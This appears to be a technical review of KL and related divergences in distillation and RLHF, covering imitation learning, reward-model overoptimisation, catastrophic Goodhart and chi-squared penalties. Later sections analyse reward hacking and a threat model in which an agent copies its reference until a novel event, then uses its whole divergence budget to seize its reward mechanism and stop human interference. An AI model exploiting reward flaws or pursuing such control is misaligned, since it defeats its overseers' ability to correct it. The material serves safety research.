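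Some papers leave this condition out. *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of on-policy distillation in which several teachers debate before they score the student's attempt. One of its lemmas states that a softmax student trained on reverse KL ends up on the target's largest mode, with a loss of −ln α, where α is that mode's share of the probability. The lemma places no limit on what the student can represent.

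A target with two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4 is a counterexample. A student that puts all its probability on the first token has a reverse KL of 0.51, and a student at 0.99 and 0.01 has a reverse KL of 0.46. From 0.99 and 0.01, raising the second token's probability lowers the divergence further, so gradient descent continues until the student reaches 0.6 and 0.4, where the divergence is zero.

Real language models are limited in how closely they can match a target, because the same parameters have to produce the right probabilities after every possible prefix. A student trained with reverse KL may therefore lose modes, but the softmax alone doesn't cause this.

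Wang and colleagues also make an argument about stability that does not depend on the missing condition. Suppose a student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it one in a million, with the rest of each distribution on one other token. The gradient of reverse KL with respect to the first token's score is about 2.0. It rises to 4.2 if the teacher's probability falls to one in a trillion, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient of Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 2.

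They recommend Jensen–Shannon for agents that use tools over many steps, because a few huge updates could destabilise training. They recommend reverse KL for writing code, because a mixture of two correct programs may not run. They report that each divergence did better than the other on the task they recommend it for. However, the gradient of forward KL is also bounded, by 1, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer Jensen–Shannon to forward KL. They reject forward KL because it makes the student cover several modes, but this is harmful only if the student cannot keep those modes apart.

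### Stopping on the way

Forward and reverse KL also behave differently when the model could eventually match its target. In the earlier bridge question, suppose the target is 0.6 for the right year, 0.3 for "I don't know" and 0.1 for a wrong year, and the student starts at 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, forward KL raises the score of "I don't know" by 0.299, while reverse KL raises it by only 0.006, even if the loss compares the full distributions. Reverse KL weights each correction by the student's own probability, so an answer with very low probability recovers slowly and may still be missing if training stops early.

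Moving towards a better teacher can temporarily make a student worse. Song and Zheng describe a proof that an idealised reverse-KL step can lower a student's expected reward even when the teacher's is higher. For example, suppose a problem has two correct methods. The student uses each 25% of the time and is wrong 50% of the time. The teacher uses the first method 59.9% of the time and the second 0.1%, and is wrong 40% of the time.

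The idealised step is a natural gradient step, whose size is measured by how much the probabilities change. Under reverse KL, the student first drops the second method, because the teacher almost never uses it. Some of the freed probability goes to wrong answers, so the student's accuracy falls from 50% to about 44% before it climbs to the teacher's 60%. Under forward KL, the same kind of training moves the probabilities in a straight line, and accuracy rises throughout.

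Go and colleagues provide early evidence on how the choice of divergence affects language models. They trained models towards explicit targets in thirteen tasks, including reducing bias, keeping summaries factual and writing code that compiles, and compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. No divergence was best on every task, and each gave a different balance between meeting the target and keeping the output varied. Jensen–Shannon often balanced the two well and frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin.

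On many targets, models trained on Jensen–Shannon were closer to the target than models trained on forward KL, even as measured by forward KL. No model of the same design can have a lower forward KL than the best forward-KL fit, so training on forward KL must have stopped short of that fit.

The size of the updates may explain why. In f-DPG, the algorithm they used, a text 1,000 times as likely under the target as under the model gets a pseudo-reward of 1,000 with forward KL, but only 6.2 with Jensen–Shannon. A few rare texts can therefore dominate the forward-KL updates.

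The differences persisted as the models grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which Go and colleagues take as a sign that they will hold for larger models. But current models are so much larger that this is a long extrapolation. The ranking also depends on how noisy training is, so a better algorithm or larger batches could change it.

### Variety lost in distillation

Distillation often falls short of its target because the student is much smaller than the teacher. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of variety in a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with reverse KL on its own text to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They had both models answer problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position. Entropy was 1.0 or higher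 at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens, but at only 6.8% of the student's.

A solution can often continue in several ways where entropy is high, so the student seems to have kept fewer of the teacher's options. However, the two percentages do not isolate the effect of reverse KL, because the models differ in size and each generated its own solutions.

Jin and colleagues kept reverse KL at every position and added forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8. They computed the forward KL over the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, so that the student would not have to learn the long tail of unlikely ones. This method preserved more of the high-entropy positions than ordinary on-policy distillation did.

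It also improved results on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Student size | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in solving a problem at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.16 points | 1.37 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 points | 2.39 points |
| 4 billion | 1.80 points | 5.05 points |

The gains are larger for repeated attempts, which is consistent with the students having kept more ways of solving a problem. Average accuracy also rose, so the extra variety did not make single attempts less accurate in these tests.

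Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives unstable updates when the teacher is uncertain, and they demonstrate this with a toy model of 80 tokens. The student could sample only from its own ten most probable tokens. The student's top token changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the benchmarks because its update rule changes only the sampled token's score. Suppose the student's ten tokens account for half of the teacher's probability and the student matches their proportions exactly. Each sampled token still gets a reward of ln 0.5 (−0.69), so its score falls until another token takes its place. In a true gradient step, the other scores would change too, and these effects would cancel on average. Some of the instability therefore comes from the simplified rule.

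Song and Zheng describe another method that combines the two directions, DistiLLM-2, which uses forward KL on answers the teacher wrote and reverse KL on answers the student wrote. They also report that without two of MiniLLM's safeguards (mixing in text sampled from the teacher and correcting for length), its reverse KL can keep falling while the student learns to write short, repetitive or meaningless answers.

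The most capable model available may be a poor teacher for a student that cannot match it closely. Song and Zheng review a study of distillation during pretraining in which a student of fixed size, with a fixed amount of training, first improved as its teacher got better, then got worse as the teacher improved further. Training the student for longer changed which teacher was best.

### Copying a more capable demonstrator

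A less capable imitator can lose variety or, worse, copy a person's failures. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that a machine that copies those failures may be the closest match to the person. Only a close copy offers the apparent safety of imitation, which is that an AI that does only what its user would do should never make a plan that the user would not. Christiano expects that most realistic systems cannot copy people exactly in any rich domain.

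In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano says that, by many natural definitions, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. The developers want a slow, successful stack, which the person never produces.

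The argument rests on three premises:

1. The imitator cannot reproduce the demonstrator's usual success.
2. It can reproduce something the demonstrator does occasionally and that the developers do not want.
3. The measure of closeness treats the imitator's own way of succeeding as no more similar to the demonstrator's success than a failure is.

The table below tests the conclusion on two robots. Both manage a fast stack once in a million trials, because forward KL would otherwise be infinite. In the remaining trials, the first robot always fails, and the second stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time.

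| Measure | Always fails | Usually stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.93 | 13.08 |
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.593 | 0.658 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Three of the four measures support Christiano. Reverse KL rules out the useful robot because the person never stacks slowly. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon slightly favour the useless robot. Total variation is the same for both, and the best possible judge could tell either robot from the person 97.5% of the time.

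The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Developers could use a distance that depends on how different two outcomes are. If a fast success is 1 unit from a slow success and 10 units from a failure, the useful robot is 0.95 units from the person and the useless one is 9.5 units away. This works for blocks because speed clearly matters less than whether the pile stands. For an essay or legal advice, someone would first have to define which differences matter, which is close to writing down the intended behaviour.

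The same problem can arise halfway through a plan. Suppose an engineer takes apart 90% of faulty machines and leaves the rest alone. She reassembles 99% of the machines she takes apart and leaves 1% in pieces. An imitator can take machines apart as well as she does, but can reassemble only 1% of them.

With forward KL, the imitator's first decision and its later skill contribute separately to the loss, so the closest match takes apart 90% of the machines, as the engineer does, but leaves 89% of all machines in pieces. With reverse KL over the whole job, the closest match is safer. It takes apart only about 9% of the machines, because the engineer so rarely leaves one in pieces.

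Applying reverse KL to each decision separately loses this advantage, and the resulting model again takes apart 90%. Song and Zheng describe a similar result, in which token-by-token training gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later. Applying reverse KL to whole plans does not solve the problem in general, because it also rules out the useful block-stacking robot.

Detecting the failure is easier than correcting it. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who always solve Sudoku puzzles and an imitator that cannot. A discriminator can recognise the imitator every time by checking the solutions, but this does not give the imitator a useful alternative it can carry out.

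### Demonstrations that the imitator can follow

Christiano considers replacing imitation with maximisation, for example by having people rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this a sensible response but wants to avoid some of maximisation's problems. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes that the person change the demonstration instead. His scheme builds on generative adversarial networks and involves Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI being trained; and Eva, a second AI that acts as the discriminator.

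1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva examines the two results and guesses who produced which.
3. Arthur learns to make his results look like Hugh's.
4. Hugh learns to make his results look like Arthur's, but he must always complete the task.
5. They repeat this until one of them can make no more progress.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would first learn that only Hugh stacks quickly. Hugh would then slow down until his successful stacks took 10 seconds, a pace Arthur can match. Because Hugh always succeeds, Eva could still tell them apart if Arthur kept failing, so Arthur can fool her only by completing the task. This assumes that Eva can learn to recognise success.

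Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. Under ordinary adversarial imitation, the discriminator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI then spends its training trying to collect them and may score very few points, even if it could otherwise score as highly as the person. In Christiano's version, the person notices the discriminator's rule and stops collecting stars.

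The scheme can teach only what both participants can do in the same way. Christiano illustrates this with a person who can move only by walking and an AI that can move only by crawling. Each can cross a room, but neither can demonstrate a method the other could use, so the AI learns nothing. A critic could fairly say that the scheme combines the limits of both. Christiano would address this by giving the human demonstrator AI assistants, which could extend what the pair can do, although he is less certain how often this would work.

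Hugh also has to understand how the discriminator identifies him. With a simple discriminator he could read the rule directly, but with a large network he might need explanations from Eva or a lot of trial and error. Christiano acknowledges that a person may find it hard to move through a game as an AI would. He suggests that the person could tell an AI-controlled character, for example, which point to move to, so that its movements look less human.

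He argues that the scheme is safer than maximisation because neither AI is trained to bring about any result in the outside world. Hugh is unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva could treat a catastrophic action as evidence that Arthur took it, and Arthur would learn to avoid such actions. This protects only against catastrophes that Eva can recognise. The essays report no experiments, and the proposal would be hardest to test where it matters most, when an AI can mislead its overseers but still cannot imitate them.

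## What a small divergence allows in rare outputs

A model can match its target closely on average and still do serious harm in a small share of its answers. A developer worried about one kind of output, such as working instructions for a weapon, needs to know how often a model could produce it at a given divergence.

### From a divergence to the probability of one event

Divide all possible answers into two groups, those that belong to some bad event and those that do not. Suppose the reference model produces the event with probability b and the trained model with probability a. Grouping answers can hide differences between two distributions but cannot create any, so the reverse KL is at least the KL between the two groupings:

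KL(π||π₀) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A model reaches this two-outcome bound exactly if it raises the probability of every answer in the event by the same factor and lowers the probability of every other answer by a second shared factor.

Pinsker's inequality is simpler and cruder. It limits the difference between a and b to √(KL/2), for either direction of KL.

Both bounds follow from the entropy inequality, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use to limit how much reward a model can gain. For any function f of the answer,

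E_π[f] ≤ KL(π||π₀) + ln E_π₀[exp(f)]

Let f equal s for answers in the event and 0 for all others. Then sa ≤ KL + ln(1 − b + b eˢ), and the best choice of s gives the two-outcome bound. The logarithm is at most sb + s²/8, so a − b ≤ KL/s + s/8. Setting s to √(8 KL) gives Pinsker's inequality.

| Reverse KL (nats) | Largest rise under Pinsker's inequality | Highest probability of an event with b = 1 in 1,000 | Highest probability of an event with b = 1 in a million |
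|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71 points | 22% | 9.5% |
| 10 | No limit | 100% | 76% |

For rare events, the two-outcome bound is far stricter than Pinsker's inequality, but at a reverse KL of 0.1 nats it still allows a one-in-a-million event to become about 12,000 times as common.

### Three models with a low divergence

Suppose a model samples from its target distribution 99% of the time and does something harmful the other 1%. It gives every answer at least 0.99 times the target's probability, so the forward KL is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The bound is the same however severe the harm is, because forward KL averages only over answers from the target.

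If the target never produces an event, a model with a forward KL of K nats produces it with probability at most 1 − e⁻ᴷ, which is about 1% when K is 0.01. But we cannot confirm from the pretraining loss that the forward KL is this low. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 0.01 nats is 0.00001 nats per token, far less than the uncertainty in the lowest achievable loss on web text.

A much worse model can also score well per token. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) mixes a good image model with noise. A text equivalent would fill 99% of its texts with random tokens and sample the other 1% from the target distribution. This model gives every text at least a hundredth of the probability that the target does, so its forward KL is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats per text. For texts of 1,000 tokens, that is at most about 0.0046 nats per token.

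Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats for images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a difference of 4.6 nats would be hard to notice. They also consider the reverse case, a model that reproduces training images 99% of the time and samples from another model the rest of the time. It makes convincing pictures, and its log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats lower than the other model's. Sample quality and likelihood are therefore largely independent.

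The noisy model might still be useful. Given part of a real image, it can fill in the rest well, because under the model that image almost certainly came from the good component. Similarly, after a few words of human writing, the noisy text model would predict the next token almost as well as the target does. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats comes from the first few tokens. The model loses this ability if it selects between noise and good text only after the prompt.

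Reverse KL, though infinite when the target rules an output out, is lenient when the reference model gives the bad output even a tiny probability. Raising an output from one in a million to one in a hundred, and scaling down everything else, adds

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

Suppose a flaw in the proxy reward gives this output a score of one million, while all others score about zero. The average proxy reward rises by about 10,000. Even with β at 1,000, the divergence penalty is only 82.

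Developers can look for such outputs by reading samples. They would probably recognise the noisy model from its first sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing an output that appears once in 100 answers, they would need to read about 300 samples. For an output that appears once in a million answers, they would need about three million.

### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the million-point example. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

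The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model has an average reward above any chosen level and a reverse KL below any chosen positive number. The proof constructs it:

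1. Choose a threshold t, and let F(t) be the reference model's probability of an answer with a reward above t.
2. Raise the total probability of these answers to c/t, keeping their proportions, and scale down all the others.
3. Each of these answers has a reward above t, so the average reward rises by at least about c when t is large.
4. The KL is at most (c/t) ln(1/F(t)) once t is large enough, because the answers that became less likely add nothing positive.
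5. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore shrinks the KL towards zero, while the gain in reward stays at c or more.

For example, if F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 100, the KL is 0.22 nats at a threshold of 10,000, about 0.003 at one million and 0.00004 at 100 million. With the exponential tail F(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction has a KL of almost 100 nats at all three thresholds.

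The construction also works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Multiplying each text's probability by a factor that depends on its reward gives a new distribution over texts, and some set of next-token probabilities produces that distribution.

If the true value V is light-tailed, applying the entropy inequality to s times the difference between V and its average under the reference model bounds the gain in V by KL/s plus a term that approaches zero as s does. The gain therefore vanishes as the KL vanishes. This means the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than under the reference model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

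For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the same argument limits the rise in average reward to σ√(2 KL), the limit that Aouad and colleagues use. With a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, the average could rise by at most 0.41 standard deviations. In the million-point example, the reward's standard deviation under the reference model is about 1,000, so the gain of 10,000 is ten standard deviations.

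The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the sum Z in the formula for the reward-tilted target is infinite, so KL-regularised training has no optimum to approach. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and KL would more likely both grow, and true value might grow with them. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed value. Their only support for this is an informal argument that, once the reward from an exploit is very large, a model gains more by making the exploit more extreme and letting ordinary quality fall than by using the exploit less.

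A model that writes texts of limited length has a finite set of outputs, so its reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether extreme rewards are common enough over the range that training can reach.

Developers can rule out the catastrophe by limiting the reward. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average can rise by at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. But limits can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose clipped reward would make it ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

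### Why independence matters

If the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true value V, optimisation does not fail in this way. Kwa and colleagues prove that when V is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the average true value at the optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. When the tilted target exists, its formula gives the intuition. It multiplies the reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, exp(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V, and exp(V/β) favours higher true value.

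If the true value V and the error X are normal with variances 4 and 1, then 80% of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. The other 20% is error, but optimisation never makes the answers worse.

Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast between heavy and light tails without using KL, by keeping only the answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value of the remaining answers approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward is then most likely to come from a very large error. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining answers grows without limit.

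Independence is a strong assumption, but requiring only that the error average zero is not enough to replace it. In one counterexample, true value is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An answer whose proxy reward passes a very high threshold then almost always has middling value and a large error. Kwa and colleagues say true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it actually approaches 1, because answers near the top of the middle range need slightly less error to pass. Their conclusion still holds, since true value stops growing however high the threshold is.

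Scores from an open reward model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normally distributed for 30,000 random token sequences. Scores from another open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, also looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, but its scores for random token sequences were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely produces outputs with extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. For the same KL divergence, a developer could raise the reward far more by keeping only the highest-scoring answer out of every 600,000 or so ordinary ones.

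Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but do not prove it, and a stronger search might find more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. They conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

To show that the failure can happen in training, researchers deliberately built a heavy-tailed error into a reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward that included a term based on how often the word "the" appeared, while the software adjusted the KL penalty to steer the divergence towards a fixed target. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the answers filled up with "the". Clipping the reward would have prevented this, and few developers would choose such a reward, so the experiment shows how the failure works but not how likely it is.

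### How true reward rises and falls

Before these theorems, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of imperfect rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters to measure true reward cheaply. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies, using reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

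Gold reward first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, although the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The peak was higher with larger proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats (N = 60,000).

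We would expect a rise proportional to √KL from the limit σ√(2 KL), but independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to have low true value. For example, a reward model might give high scores to features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in the experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors.

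In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two. The event bounds also show this. At 10 nats, the two-outcome bound allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 76%. Best-of-60,000 has about the same KL but cannot raise that probability above 6%, because the event must first appear among the 60,000 samples. This limit does not apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning.

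Later work found similar curves without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods like DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent normal variables. It limits the gain in true reward to

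σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about ln(2pM), further drift cannot raise this limit. Data helps slowly too. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data's part of the limit by only 37%.

The measured peaks closely followed the square root of ln M. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The difference was clearer for larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted up to 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed model, which for best-of-N corresponds to a divergence of about 8 nats, so they did not test what reinforcement learning finds at larger divergences.

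### A penalty on large probability ratios

One option is to replace the KL penalty with one that grows more when a model makes rare outputs common. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses chi-squared, the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference model π₀. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a chi-squared of about 100, compared with a KL of 0.082.

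Chi-squared directly limits the damage from an inaccurate reward. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on an answer. The average size of the error under the trained model equals the reference model's average of (π/π₀)|e|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(E_π₀[e²])

The last factor measures the error on answers from the reference model, and preference data can keep this error small. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for differences between rewards, since preferences provide information only about those differences.

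The same inequality rules out catastrophic Goodhart for many heavy-tailed rewards. The average proxy reward can rise by at most its standard deviation under the reference model times √χ². If that standard deviation is finite, the gain must shrink to zero as chi-squared does. In the million-point example, the limit is 1,000 × √100 = 10,000, which is exactly the gain the flaw produced. The protection therefore requires a large enough penalty and a reward with finite variance.

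Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO. It replaces β ln(π/π₀) in DPO's loss with β(π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀)) and clips the difference between the two answers' values. The logarithm corresponds to a small KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so DPO's algebra still works. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum under KL alone can make an answer up to e^(R/β) times as likely as before. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

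Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, and the reference model gives a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5 half the time. It gives two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The remaining answer has a reward of 0. In about 13% of datasets neither rare answer appears, so the reward model has no evidence about which is good and may choose the wrong one. If it does, the optima are:

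| Model | Safe answer | Bad rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.002 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.47 |

A larger β fixes most of the problem for DPO in this small example. Huang and colleagues give a harder example in which no value of β works well.

The main theorem on χPO compares it with any other model π\*. With the best β, the true reward of χPO falls short of π\*'s by an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average of π\*/π₀ under π\*. C is low when the reference model π₀ often gives the answers that π\* gives most. χPO can perform nearly as well as any model that the data covers well, whereas known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered model that training could choose.

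The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimum, and that the implied rewards are bounded. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know. Choosing β without knowing C gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to C/√n.

The penalty also discourages good answers that are rare. For a model that always gives one answer, C is one divided by the reference model's probability of that answer. Matching such a model takes about 50 times as many comparisons if the reference gives the answer 1% of the time instead of 50%. Choosing β is therefore a compromise, because a high value discourages good answers and a low value lets the model exploit errors in the reward.

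Huang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to compare the methods on summarising online posts. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

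The best results of the two methods are within the margin of error of each other. χPO holds up much better under long training and a weak penalty, though its results also declined after four passes at the higher β. Comparing the methods at the same β somewhat favours χPO, because its penalty is stronger and kept the model closer to the reference.

The guarantee cannot extend to every kind of preference. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no single reward function can represent those preferences. For such cases, Huang and colleagues construct two problems that no method can distinguish from the data, even though the data covers the best model in each. Any method therefore makes a substantial error on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. Huang and colleagues also offer an iterative version of χPO for this setting, but its guarantee requires the data to cover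 models that do well against whatever model it learns, as well as the best model.

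## A learned reference model as a limit on reward seeking

The plan with the highest reward may be one that the reward's designers never considered. Developers can hope that a KL penalty will rule out such plans, because a model that has to stay close to the behaviour of people they trust should do nothing that those people would not do.

This would work well if the reference distribution were the people's actual behaviour. An action they never take would have probability zero, and a model that gave it any probability, even one in a billion, would have an infinite reverse KL. But nobody can query that distribution, so developers use a model trained on what people have written and done. That model only approximates their behaviour, and training can exploit its errors, much as a student model can exploit its teacher's errors in distillation.

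Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal learned reference leaves a capable agent too much freedom. They trust the people the reference imitates only to avoid the particular harm in question. They also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous in itself. An agent in the real world might be able to secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the mechanism that assigns it and stopping people from interfering. A penalty meant to keep such an agent safe must therefore at least prevent it from reaching near-maximal reward.

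### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Their first result uses a coin, which a trusted person always shows as tails. An imitator trained on the person shows heads 1% of the time, and so does a policy trained with a penalty for drifting from the imitator. The policy matches the imitator exactly, so the penalty is zero. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, but the reverse KL from the policy to the person is infinite because the policy sometimes shows heads and the person never does. Replacing 1% with a smaller positive probability makes the forward KL as small as we like, but the reverse KL stays infinite.

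KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the person, while the policy is far from the person. The two training steps also use KL in different directions, which makes the problem worse. Training the imitator lowers the forward KL from the person, which hardly penalises giving a small probability to actions the person never takes. Reinforcement learning then limits the reverse KL from the policy to the imitator. Neither step limits the reverse KL from the policy to the person, which is what the developers care about.

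The gap also appears when the person takes an action very rarely rather than never. If the person takes it once in a billion attempts and the imitator once in a thousand, they are only 0.001 nats apart. A policy with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats from the imitator can take the action 3.7% of the time, which is 37 million times as often as the person does. Its reverse KL from the person is then about 0.61 nats.

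### An ideal imitator in a new situation

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator considers every program that could have produced the person's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L) and gains weight by predicting the observed actions well. The imitator's probability for an action is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities.

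The argument has four premises:

1. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator cannot rule out everything that the person would in fact never do.
2. It is especially slow to rule out behaviour with a short description, because short programs start with more weight.
3. Reward seeking has a short description. An instruction to search for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some value v takes little code, however elaborate the resulting plan.
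4. Reinforcement learning can find behaviour to which the imitator gives a small probability, and make it common.

The proof turns the first three premises into a number:

1. Take an event E that is happening for the first time.
2. For each program the imitator considers, write a second one that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then follows the reward-seeking policy.
3. The second program is at most Δ bits longer. These bits describe the event, the reward, the value to beat, and the code for searching and switching. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
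4. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so no amount of earlier data can have changed the ratio of their weights.
5. Adding up over all programs, the reward-seeking ones hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is then at most Δ ln 2, and so is its average, the reverse KL. If Δ is 100 bits, the reward-seeking policy is at most 69 nats from the imitator. The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives 144 nats with the natural logarithm. The printed limit is still true but looser. The correct one is slightly more worrying because it guarantees that the reward-seeking policy is closer to the imitator.

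This limit has no term for the person's caution, the amount of training data, or how long the agent acts. More data helps only by using up simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Some very late moments, such as time step 2^1000, are still easy to describe. An agent can copy the imitator while it waits for such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget at once.

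The theorem does not give the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe its fixed part as small, about the length of the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If the total came to 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. That is a very large divergence for one short answer, but over 100,000 tokens it averages about 0.007 nats per token.

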